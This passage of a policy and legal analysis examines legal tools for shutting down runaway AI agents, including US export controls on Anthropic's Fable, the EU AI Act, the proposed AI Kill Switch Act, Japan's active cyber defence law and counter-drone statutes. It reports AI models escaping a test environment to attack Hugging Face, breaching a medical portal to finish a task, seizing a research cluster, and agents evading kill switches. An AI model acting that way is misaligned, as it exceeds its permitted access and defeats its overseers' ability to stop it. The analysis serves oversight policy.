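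The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein says nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners and did not specify which uses were at issue. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

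More fundamentally, using a model may not export anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to their home country (a "deemed export"). But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that a rival might train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. The Harvard analysis finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person might, with effort, work out its source code.

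Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic. He thinks answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology, although that would not obviously justify banning every foreign user. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond any power Congress had granted. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

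The dispute ended by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

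The episode shows that an order can work within hours when the developer runs the model itself, sees the order promptly and chooses to comply. But it is a poor precedent for stopping a runaway agent, because the department was restricting who could use a model, and no agent had escaped anyone's control. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running the models on its own test systems, so a ban on foreign users would not have addressed the problem.

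The government also uses informal pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had set up an explicitly voluntary framework for testing models before release. By October, the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. A company may well comply with such a request, but an outsider cannot easily tell what would trigger one or how to challenge it.

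### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives regulators separate powers over general-purpose models and over the finished systems that companies build with them. The European Commission supervises the models and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same rules apply to foreign providers that place a model on the EU market, and most must appoint a representative in the EU.

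The process would normally take weeks or months. The Commission may begin by asking for documents, testing the model and holding a formal dialogue with the provider. The provider ordinarily gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, although the Commission can skip this step in an urgent case. It could move quite fast if it already had good evidence, but the Act gives it no dedicated emergency procedure and no deadline measured in hours.

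National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, which would include many agents. If a system presents a risk and breaks the EU AI Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, at most 15 working days away. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. If the company does nothing, the authority can impose temporary restrictions itself.

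These powers mainly concern what companies may sell or put into use in the EU. A model that a foreign company withdraws from the EU market can keep running abroad and attack European hospitals from there. The Act also largely exempts research and testing on models before their release, so it probably would not have covered the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

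### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want a law written specifically for this purpose. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to slow, suspend or shut down its system. It was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It does not appear to have become law, since Arnold and Amdur (2026) were still urging Congress to act on 2 December in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*.

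Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July. Sponsors can change a bill until they introduce it, so the official version prevails wherever the two differ. Under the draft, a company has to meet three conditions before the law applies to it:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
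- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The secretary would update the definitions every year. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

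The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that an AI system has (1) sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down, (2) unintentionally killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage, (3) concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or (4) pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

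The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so suspending one account may be enough. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials then check that the company has done so.

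The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the revenue condition would owe a full year of its AI revenue after 25 days. The secretary can impose these fines only after notice and a hearing, so in the first few hours they put pressure on the company mainly as a threat.

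### What the bill would miss

The requirement that an incident has already occurred limits action against runaway agents less than action against models that might become dangerous. An agent that starts pursuing the wrong goal already meets the fourth definition, even if nobody has died. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a solution to both the Fable episode and the Hugging Face attack. But the draft would probably not have allowed an order over Fable in June, because Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in its safeguards and no model had escaped control.

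It is also uncertain whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, because the draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. The draft defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers plainly were not, so the exclusion is better read as ending when the agent leaves the test environment. But OpenAI could argue that "other structured testing", which the draft does not define, is a broader phrase. Congress could fix this by stating that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

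OpenAI could also argue that the draft doesn't apply because it had never sold the unreleased research model. The draft covers companies that sell a technology and earn $500 million from "such technology", a condition OpenAI easily meets with its public products. A court would have to decide whether the condition applies to a company's AI technology as a whole or to each system separately.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is even harder to fit into the draft bill. OpenAI intended the agent to research medical spending, but presumably not to breach the portal to do it. The bill's definition of loss of control focuses on unintended goals, although it also mentions behaviour that goes against the developer's or operator's instructions in high-stakes settings. The bill should explicitly cover agents that break the law to finish an assigned task, because this is one of the most likely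 failures.

The size conditions leave a larger gap. A small company can rent powerful servers, download a model's weights and set an agent to work without selling anything. The government could not use the Act against that company. It could order a large developer to suspend the company's account, but only if the agent depended on a model that the developer was still serving.

### Anthropic's bill

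On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before forcing a shutdown, whereas the Kill Switch Act would let the government act first and defend its order later.

Under a draft AI bill tied to Anthropic, the department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, before a judge could block a model's release or use (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a halt could last 45 days, and that the draft has a revenue test of $500 million and a training threshold of 10^25 calculations.

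Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft bill's court procedure. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which could remove a legal option that victims have today.

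*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese analysis, adds that under the draft no other federal agency could halt a frontier model on its own. This restriction would apparently have ruled out the June directive, and that may be its purpose. The analysis also notes that no publicly disclosed AI incident has been serious enough to meet the draft's threshold.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a judge. In June, officials shut down its product based on a secret letter and disputed evidence, and the company said then that it would support a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Courts can also be quick, as the same-day order against Trickbot showed. The threshold is the bigger obstacle, because a government with only a few hours would have to prove an imminent catastrophe from incomplete logs. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the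 wording on state law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new agency that could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, including a 30-day deadline for explaining its decision in writing. This is a sensible way to deal with a flaw like the one in Fable, but it is much too slow for an attack in progress. The safest design for an attack is probably an order that takes effect immediately and expires within a day or two unless a judge extends it.

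### Objections to a kill switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. The Kill Switch Act settles who decides but is vaguer on the other two points. An order might suspend one account or a model that millions of people use, with only the word "proportionate" to guide the choice. The definition of loss of control is also so broad that a chatbot that persistently ignored a trivial instruction might arguably meet it. Requiring a minimum level of harm, even a low one, would help.

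Hugging Face's chief executive also has doubts, although an attack on his company helped inspire the bill. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he wants companies to be required to report attacks by AI agents publicly, but did not endorse the power to throttle or shut down models. His priority makes sense, because in July a shutdown power would have been useless until someone found out whose agents were responsible.

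Others reject the idea altogether. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine an agent that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers, and they argue that such science fiction makes bad policy. The scenario was less far-fetched than they suggest, since OpenAI's models had gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters that same month. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, warns of serious harm to competition and security. The revenue condition should spare small competitors most of the direct cost. The security concern is harder to dismiss, because hackers would want to target a mechanism that can switch off a widely used model.

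The sponsors made their case before these objections appeared, and it only partly answers some of them. Rep. Ted Lieu's office stresses that no law requires developers to be able to shut their systems down, and that the government would start with milder steps, such as slowing a system. One supporter quoted by the office compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster. According to a later opinion article on the office's website, federal action would hold companies accountable without stopping them from innovating. None of this explains how officials would tell a real emergency from a false alarm, which is the hardest part of using the power well.

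### When nobody can find the operator

An order to the operator is useless if the operator has disappeared, gone bankrupt or hidden its identity. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) reports on a paper arguing that the next big risk is agents that never stop. If an agent could pay for its own servers, it might outlast the company that launched it. Fines would not deter it, and there would be nobody to hold in contempt of court.

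The government can still send orders to the companies the agent depends on. The host can switch off the servers, the developer can close the account, and a payment company can freeze the money that pays for both. These companies may welcome an order because it protects them from a customer who later claims they broke a contract. US courts can sometimes require an uninvolved company to help carry out another court order. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), for example, the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

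Such orders work best when the agent needs one supplier that it cannot easily replace. The clearest example is a model that runs only in its developer's data centres. If the agent uses downloaded weights and can rent servers from dozens of companies, officials have to find each new host and send another order, probably more slowly than the agent can move. If the host is missing or refuses to help, officials would have to consider entering the machine and disabling the agent themselves, which requires a different legal power.

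### What Country A can do for the hospitals

In the hospital case, suppose officials in Country C, where the hospitals are, call their counterparts in Country A during the first hour and send them the hospitals' logs. Because the company is based in Country A, a court there can order it to shut down its agent even though the servers are abroad. If Country A's law resembles current US law, the government first needs a judge and a legal claim against the company. That could take most of the six hours, and the order might not help because the company isn't answering.

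Officials should therefore look for someone else who can stop the agent. They could visit the company's directors or engineers at home with a court order, since any employee with the right password could shut the agent down in minutes. If the model's developer is also in Country A and serves the model over the internet, an order to the developer would be even better, because the developer could suspend the company's account without affecting Country B's servers or their 3,000 other customers. The hospitals would still have to remove any programs the agent had left in their systems.

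A law like the Kill Switch Act would save time because the government would not need to go to court first. It would probably not cover the company, because the company's AI revenue may be far below $500 million, but it could cover a large developer. The draft does not require the people harmed to be in the United States, so an attack on foreign hospitals could qualify if Country A had the same law. But under the draft the secretary "may" issue an order and does not have to, so Country C could not insist on one. Officials in Country A might hesitate to disrupt a major domestic company to help foreigners.

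Under a law like Anthropic's, the government would have to convince a judge that the attack was likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This might be possible with 12 hospitals about to stop surgery, but someone would have to gather the medical evidence within the six hours. Under a law like the EU's, officials might use the exception for urgent cases, but they would probably still be preparing the file when the time ran out.

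Whichever law applies, Country A should consider the locked records before it orders a shutdown, because the key to them may exist only in a running server's memory and could be lost when the server is switched off. A good order would tell the company or the developer to stop the agent from acting, save the key and all activity records, and only then shut everything down.

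## When may officials enter a machine and disable an agent themselves?

When no company will carry out an order, some countries let their own officials enter a machine over the internet and remove a harmful program without the owner's help. US officials do this with criminal search warrants, while Japan gave its police a dedicated power that took effect in October 2026. Lawmakers designed both for hackers and malware, so it is unclear how well they fit an agent that a lawful company runs.

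### Remote search warrants in the United States

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants in the United States. Under the old rule, judges could authorise searches only of property in their own district, with limited exceptions, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) explains. That worked for houses and cars, but one piece of malware can infect computers in dozens of the country's 94 federal court districts, and investigators may not know where a computer is.

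An amendment that took effect in December 2016 lets a single judge authorise a remote search beyond the district in two more situations. The first is when somebody has used technology to conceal where the computer or information is. The second is an investigation of the damage offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, if the damaged computers are in five or more districts. In both cases officials may search the computers and "seize or copy" information on them. Deletion is not in the rule's text, but the Justice Department treats it as a kind of seizure, and judges have repeatedly granted warrants on that basis.

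In January 2025, for example, the department announced the removal of PlugX, malware that lets hackers explore, copy and delete files on Windows computers. This version spread through USB devices, and the department links it to a hacking group that the Chinese government paid. Infected computers contacted a control server whose address the hackers had written into the program. French police gained access to that server, and the French security company Sekoia.io had found a way to command PlugX to delete itself.

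The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant sets out the plan. When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police would request its internet address and, if it was in the United States, send the self-delete command. The command stopped the program and removed its files and startup settings. The FBI had tested it and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. The warrant did not let agents read the owners' files or change anything else on the machines.

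The department obtained nine of these 14-day warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. They led to the removal of PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

Most owners did not know that their computers were infected, and nobody asked their permission. Rule 41 requires officials to make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but a judge can allow them to wait. The FBI argued that early publicity would give the hackers a chance to alter the malware. It planned to send the warrant afterwards to the affected customers' internet providers, ask them to pass it on, and publish a notice on its website.

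Earlier operations differed in how far the FBI went. In 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice applied to uninstall web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control, from Microsoft Exchange email servers (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021). A 2021 warrant against the Emotet malware, which accompanies *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (Newman, 2021), barred FBI agents from changing how the infected machines worked beyond the steps it listed.

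The FBI changed router settings when it dismantled the KV Botnet, a network of outdated home and office routers that hackers linked to China used to disguise their location. It deleted the malware, then sent a further command to keep the routers from contacting the hackers or being reinfected, according to 山口 (2025), *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a commentary from the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. Owners could undo the second change by restarting their routers.

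### Would a malware warrant fit an AI agent?

The precedent fits best where an agent has copied itself, or planted helper programs, on strangers' computers across the country. The owners of those computers are victims, like the owners of computers infected with PlugX, and a judge could let the FBI delete the copies and helper programs. Finding the copies might be harder than finding PlugX, because computers with PlugX contacted one known server and an agent's copies would not have to.

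A warrant fits less well when the target is the server from which a company runs its own agent. The five-district provision covers computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, but this server is undamaged and causes damage elsewhere. If investigators know where the server is, they can apply for an ordinary warrant in that district. If the agent hides the server's location behind a chain of relays, they may be able to use the provision on concealed computers.

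Any of these warrants requires probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or something used to commit one. Probable cause was easy to show for PlugX, because nobody installs such a program on thousands of strangers' computers by accident. A company whose agent misbehaves may not have intended any damage, and a judge could refuse the warrant if the evidence points to an accident. If the company had ignored a warning, that would again help to show what it knew.

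Deleting a company's agent is also more serious than deleting PlugX, which was worthless to the people whose computers it infected. An agent may be valuable property and may be doing useful work for other customers. A sensible warrant would let officials copy and pause the agent, and leave deletion for a later hearing. Testing would also be less reassuring. The FBI could test the PlugX command on a program whose behaviour it understood, but an agent might respond to an interruption in a way no test had produced, for instance by restarting from a backup.

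Getting a warrant need not take long, because an officer can swear to the facts by telephone, as the FBI did in the PlugX case. Officials might not need a warrant if lives were in danger. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court held that police may enter a home without one to help a person who is seriously injured or about to be. The reasoning could extend to a server that is endangering patients, but the case concerned a fight in a kitchen, and officials who relied on it to disable a company's software would be taking a legal risk.

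### Japan's active cyber defence law

On 16 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed two laws on what it calls active cyber defence. Act 42 covers incident reporting, the collection of communications data and oversight. Act 43 amends older laws, including the one on police duties, to let officials enter and neutralise servers. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), an independent oversight commission started work on 1 April 2026, the power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October, and the power to collect communications data will follow by 23 November 2027. Until officials can collect that data, they will depend heavily on victims and allies to tell them which servers to enter. Critical infrastructure companies have had to report serious incidents since October, which should help.

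A bill from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, puts the police power in a new Article 6-2 of the Police Duties Execution Act. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary skills. These officers may act when they find communications or data that someone is using, or appears to be using, for a cyberattack or other wrongful act involving information technology. The need to act must also be urgent because serious harm to life, health or property is otherwise likely.

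The officer can then order the server's administrator to delete the harmful data or take other steps normally necessary to prevent the harm, or can connect to the server and take those steps directly. When connected, the officer can inspect the data that governs how the server operates, but only as far as preventing the harm requires. The officer must not needlessly disrupt anyone's legitimate business.

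An officer normally needs the oversight commission's approval first. The officer can act without it if the server is already sending traffic that seriously disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, important computers (including government systems and critical infrastructure), or if there is some other special reason why the officer cannot wait. An officer who acts without approval must promptly tell the commission, which then reviews whether the action was proper. If it was not, the commission can recommend changes to the police, but it has no power under Article 6-2 to punish anyone or order compensation.

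The police must notify the server's administrator without delay after acting, unless they cannot find the administrator or the notice would hamper their efforts to prevent the harm.

This law suits a runaway agent better than a US warrant does. The police do not have to identify a suspect or show that anyone intended damage, and they can start once they suspect that data is part of a wrongful act. A company could argue that an accident is not a "wrongful act", but that argument would be weak if the agent were breaking into hospitals, because the article is about preventing harm and contains nothing about anyone's guilt.

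The armed forces have a narrower role. The prime minister can order them to act only against an attack by people outside Japan that is especially sophisticated, organised and planned. The attack must be likely to cause a failure that gravely endangers national security or the public, the forces must have indispensable skills or information, and the commission that supervises the police must request or accept their help. They then work jointly with the police for a period the prime minister sets. An attack by an agent that had escaped its operator would probably not qualify, because nobody would have organised or planned it. Separate provisions let the forces protect their own computers and, on request, those of US forces in Japan.

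Japan Press Weekly, a partisan opponent of the law, complains that police can neutralise servers without a court warrant. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* finds it unclear how independent and effective the commission will be. A specialised commission may well understand a server better than a local judge, but it will earn trust only if it sometimes refuses requests. It has existed for only eight months.

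### Japan's case for acting on servers abroad

Recorded Future reports that 99.4% of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses. Japan's law therefore lets officials act on foreign servers but adds further steps. If the police lack good reason to think a server is in Japan, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and they must consult the foreign minister first. The result of that consultation goes to the oversight commission with the request for approval.

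The Japanese National Security Council's guideline *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (26 December 2025) also requires the council, in which the prime minister meets senior ministers, to deliberate on a response policy before officials act on any server abroad. The National Cybersecurity Office then divides the work between the police and the armed forces, and ministers report back to the council afterwards.

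The guideline is designed for campaigns in which the same attacker repeatedly uses the same methods against the same kind of target. Once the council has discussed a policy for such a campaign, officials can move quickly. But a runaway agent may appear without warning, before there is a policy to rely on. The urgent exception in Article 6-2 waives only the oversight commission's approval, so the consultation with the foreign minister is still required. The guideline itself has no emergency exception, so ministers would have to hold both the council discussion and the consultation within hours.

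The government justifies action abroad as policing rather than self-defence. As 山口 recounts, officials told parliament that they would take only the minimum steps needed to prevent serious harm, and that they did not expect to damage a server physically or seriously impair its normal functions. They also said that international law permits such action in certain circumstances. The government's expert panel thought the plea of necessity would be easier to use than countermeasures, because a state that takes countermeasures has to prove that the other state broke the law first. Necessity would suit an accidental attack by a private company's agent, where perhaps no state has broken the law.

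山口 accepts that either argument could work but warns that some states regard any unauthorised entry into a server on their territory as a breach of sovereignty. Politicians have sometimes described the new power less modestly. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior figure in the administration who compared it to being able to strike enemy bases. Foreign governments are more likely to remember that comparison than the assurances about proportionality.

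Japan seems willing to use the power. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a ministerial meeting on 26 October that once the government understood an attack, it would choose from options that included neutralisation and carry out its choice (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議*, 2026).

### Switzerland's narrower power

Switzerland gave a comparable power to its intelligence service instead of its police. Under the Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, the service may enter a computer that someone is using to attack Swiss critical infrastructure. For a computer in Switzerland, it needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court and then from the defence minister, who must consult two other ministers. In an emergency, the service's director can order immediate entry but must apply to the court within 24 hours. For a computer abroad, the Federal Council (the cabinet)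 decides without court approval.

Swiss law is more restrictive than Japanese law about what officials may do next. The service may "disrupt, prevent or slow down" access to information, which would cover cutting an agent off from hospital records but probably not deleting the agent's model. The 24-hour rule is a good compromise for emergencies, because the service can act at once but must still justify its action to a judge the next day.

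### Counter-drone law

The closest US precedent for disabling someone else's autonomous machine concerns drones. A drone flying towards a stadium may be under a pilot's control or following a programmed route, and the police may not know who launched it or why. As with an AI agent, they may have only minutes to act, and the operator may be a criminal or merely careless.

Until Congress intervened, an official who stopped a drone risked committing several federal crimes. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down could be aircraft sabotage and seizing control of it could be aircraft piracy. Reading its radio signals could breach the wiretap law, and taking over its control system could breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also bars private firms from hacking back. Congress wrote these laws to protect airliners, phone calls and office computers, and included no general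 exception for dangerous drones.

Congress first gave the Defense and Energy Departments special powers over drones in 2016. In 2018 it added the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, and exempted them from specific criminal laws, including the hacking law. Their officials could track a drone, warn its operator, take control of it or use reasonable force to destroy it, all without the operator's consent. But they could do this only against a credible threat to certain places and operations, such as federal prisons and some large public events.

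The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended the power beyond these departments. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* reports that state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies now have it too. They may act against a credible threat to people, critical infrastructure or large public gatherings, among other things. They must first complete training and obtain certification from the attorney general, according to *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, an alert from the airport executives' association AAAE. In July 2026, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security published an interim rule implementing the Act, which Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes.

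Adams, in *Breaking the Law Within the Law*, writes that local officers now have a legal way to stop drones if they can "break the law within the confines of the law". Adams works for DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment, but the phrase fairly describes how the statute works. The statute left some disputes open. CTIA, the mobile phone industry's association, has challenged related decisions by the Federal Communications Commission, arguing that one of them conflicts with the commission's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). A law on disabling AI agents would probably cause similar disputes if Congress overlooked a relevant statute, such as one protecting stored emails.

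Drone law, unlike Rule 41, lets officials act on a threat without first linking it to a crime. A similar law for AI agents could let certified teams disable an agent that posed a credible threat to a listed kind of system, such as a hospital or power grid, whatever its operator intended. The new law would need to authorise this explicitly, because the hacking law's exemption for police work does not itself permit officials to enter a machine.

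The comparison with drones is limited because officers can usually see a drone, and bringing it down ends the threat. An agent may be running in several places at once, on machines that also hold other people's data, and the machine officers find may be a relay that belongs to another victim. Congress should therefore require stronger evidence of the agent's location than drone law does, and prefer pausing the agent to destroying it.

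### Safeguards

The three main laws protect owners in different ways.

| Safeguard | US remote warrant | Japan's police power | US counter-drone law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A judge, before each warrant | The oversight commission, except in urgent cases; extra steps for servers abroad | Training and certification for local agencies, but no judge for each drone |
| Notice to the owner | Reasonable efforts, which a judge can allow officials to delay | Without delay, with exceptions | A prior warning is optional |
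| Reporting | An account to the court | The commission reviews urgent cases; ministers report to the National Security Council | Briefings to Congress |
| Time limit | 14 days in the PlugX case | None in Article 6-2 for the police; the prime minister sets one for the armed forces | None for each operation, but the 2018 power had an expiry date, which Congress kept extending |

Prior approval is the hardest of these to keep as agents get faster. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds, while official procedures take minutes or longer. It proposes that people set the limits of an automated defence in advance and audit its actions afterwards. This makes sense for a grid operator that disconnects its own equipment, but it is riskier for police who enter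 a stranger's server, because a mistake harms someone who never agreed to those limits. Most emergencies also leave time to telephone a judge, and even a ten-minute call could reveal that the police have the wrong machine.

Officials may well use their own AI agents for this work. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that nothing in the US memorandum on hiring private hackers rules this out, and recommends realistic testing, tamper-proof logs and a built-in way to shut the agents down. Without such safeguards, an agent that police send to stop a runaway agent could also get out of control.

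### What Country B's police can do for the hospitals

In the hospital case, the 40 servers are in Country B, so Country B's police can act on them without raising any question about another state's territory. Country C should immediately send those police the hospitals' logs and proof that the company in Country A has ignored warnings.

The police know where the servers are, so if Country B has a law like Rule 41, they can ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant by telephone. The main obstacle is showing probable cause, because the company may never have intended an attack. The judge should limit the warrant to the agent's account and programs to protect the 3,000 other customers.

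A law like Japan's would be easier to use, because the danger to patients is clear and the police would not need to show a crime. The part of the urgent exception that covers attacks on important computers might not apply, because it is meant for a country's own systems and these hospitals are foreign. The police could instead rely on the lack of time to get approval. But six hours may be enough for the oversight commission to answer, so the police should apply immediately and prepare to act while they wait.

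Under a law like the one for drones, a certified team could act as soon as it identified a credible threat. That would be the fastest option, provided the law protected people and hospitals outside Country B. A legislature thinking mainly of its own stadiums and power stations could easily overlook those abroad.

Whichever law applies, the police should send someone to the data centre while others work remotely. Even if the host isn't answering its telephone, a technician on site may know which programs belong to which customer. As with a shutdown order, the police should save the key to the patient records before pausing the agent's programs and blocking its connections. They should leave the other customers' files alone and tell the host and the company what they have done.

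If nobody can separate the agent from the other customers, the police could ask network companies to block traffic between the 40 servers and the hospitals. That would protect any records the agent had not yet locked while disrupting others little, but the hospitals would still need the key. If Country B's police cannot legally get it or do not act in time, Country C would have to decide whether to enter the servers itself.

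## Does disabling an agent on a server in another country breach international law?

A state that disables an agent abroad needs a legal excuse only if the act would otherwise be unlawful. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. States largely accept the Articles as customary law, meaning rules that arise from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

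When officials disable an agent, attribution is seldom in doubt, because the acts of a state's police, armed forces and intelligence services count as the state's own. Schmitt (2020) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that the same applies to a private security firm acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. That would probably cover the US companies now allowed to enter foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf, since officials approve every operation. A state is also responsible if it uses its own AI agent to disable the other one. It is harder to determine whether the state has breached an obligation, and three obligations are relevant.

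### Sovereignty, policing and intervention

Territorial sovereignty is a state's exclusive right to exercise public authority on its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A server falls under the territorial sovereignty of the country where it is located, whether the government or a private company owns it.

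A narrower rule bars a state from enforcing its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. Police may not cross a border to arrest a suspect, serve a summons or search an office, even if they do no damage. Schmitt applies the rule to software that police send into a foreign criminal network to disable it or collect evidence. Goldsmith and Loomis, in *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*, accept this rule, though they doubt many of the other limits that scholars place on cyber operations. But they confine it to law enforcement, so it might not cover a cyber security agency that enters a server only to rescue patient records. Their reading is a problem for Japan, whose government describes its new power over foreign servers as policing.

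The third obligation is not to intervene in another state's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a prohibited intervention must use coercion and must concern something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Whether an operation meets this test depends heavily on its purpose. Schmitt gives the example of a state that uses ransomware against another country's only international port. This is a prohibited intervention if the state wants to force the other country to route its trade differently, but not if it merely wants money.

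States define coercion differently. The Netherlands describes it as compelling a state to do something it would not otherwise do. Braverman, then the UK's attorney general, argued in the 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* that depriving a state of control over matters it is entitled to decide can be enough, even if nobody can point to a particular decision that changed. On either definition, stopping a runaway agent would rarely be coercive, because the injured state wants to end the attack, not change the policies of the state where the servers are located. Keeping the servers offline until that state passed a stricter AI law would be coercive.

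### How much intrusion breaches sovereignty?

According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, more than 100 states have individually or jointly published views on how international law applies to cyberspace. They disagree sharply about what sovereignty forbids.

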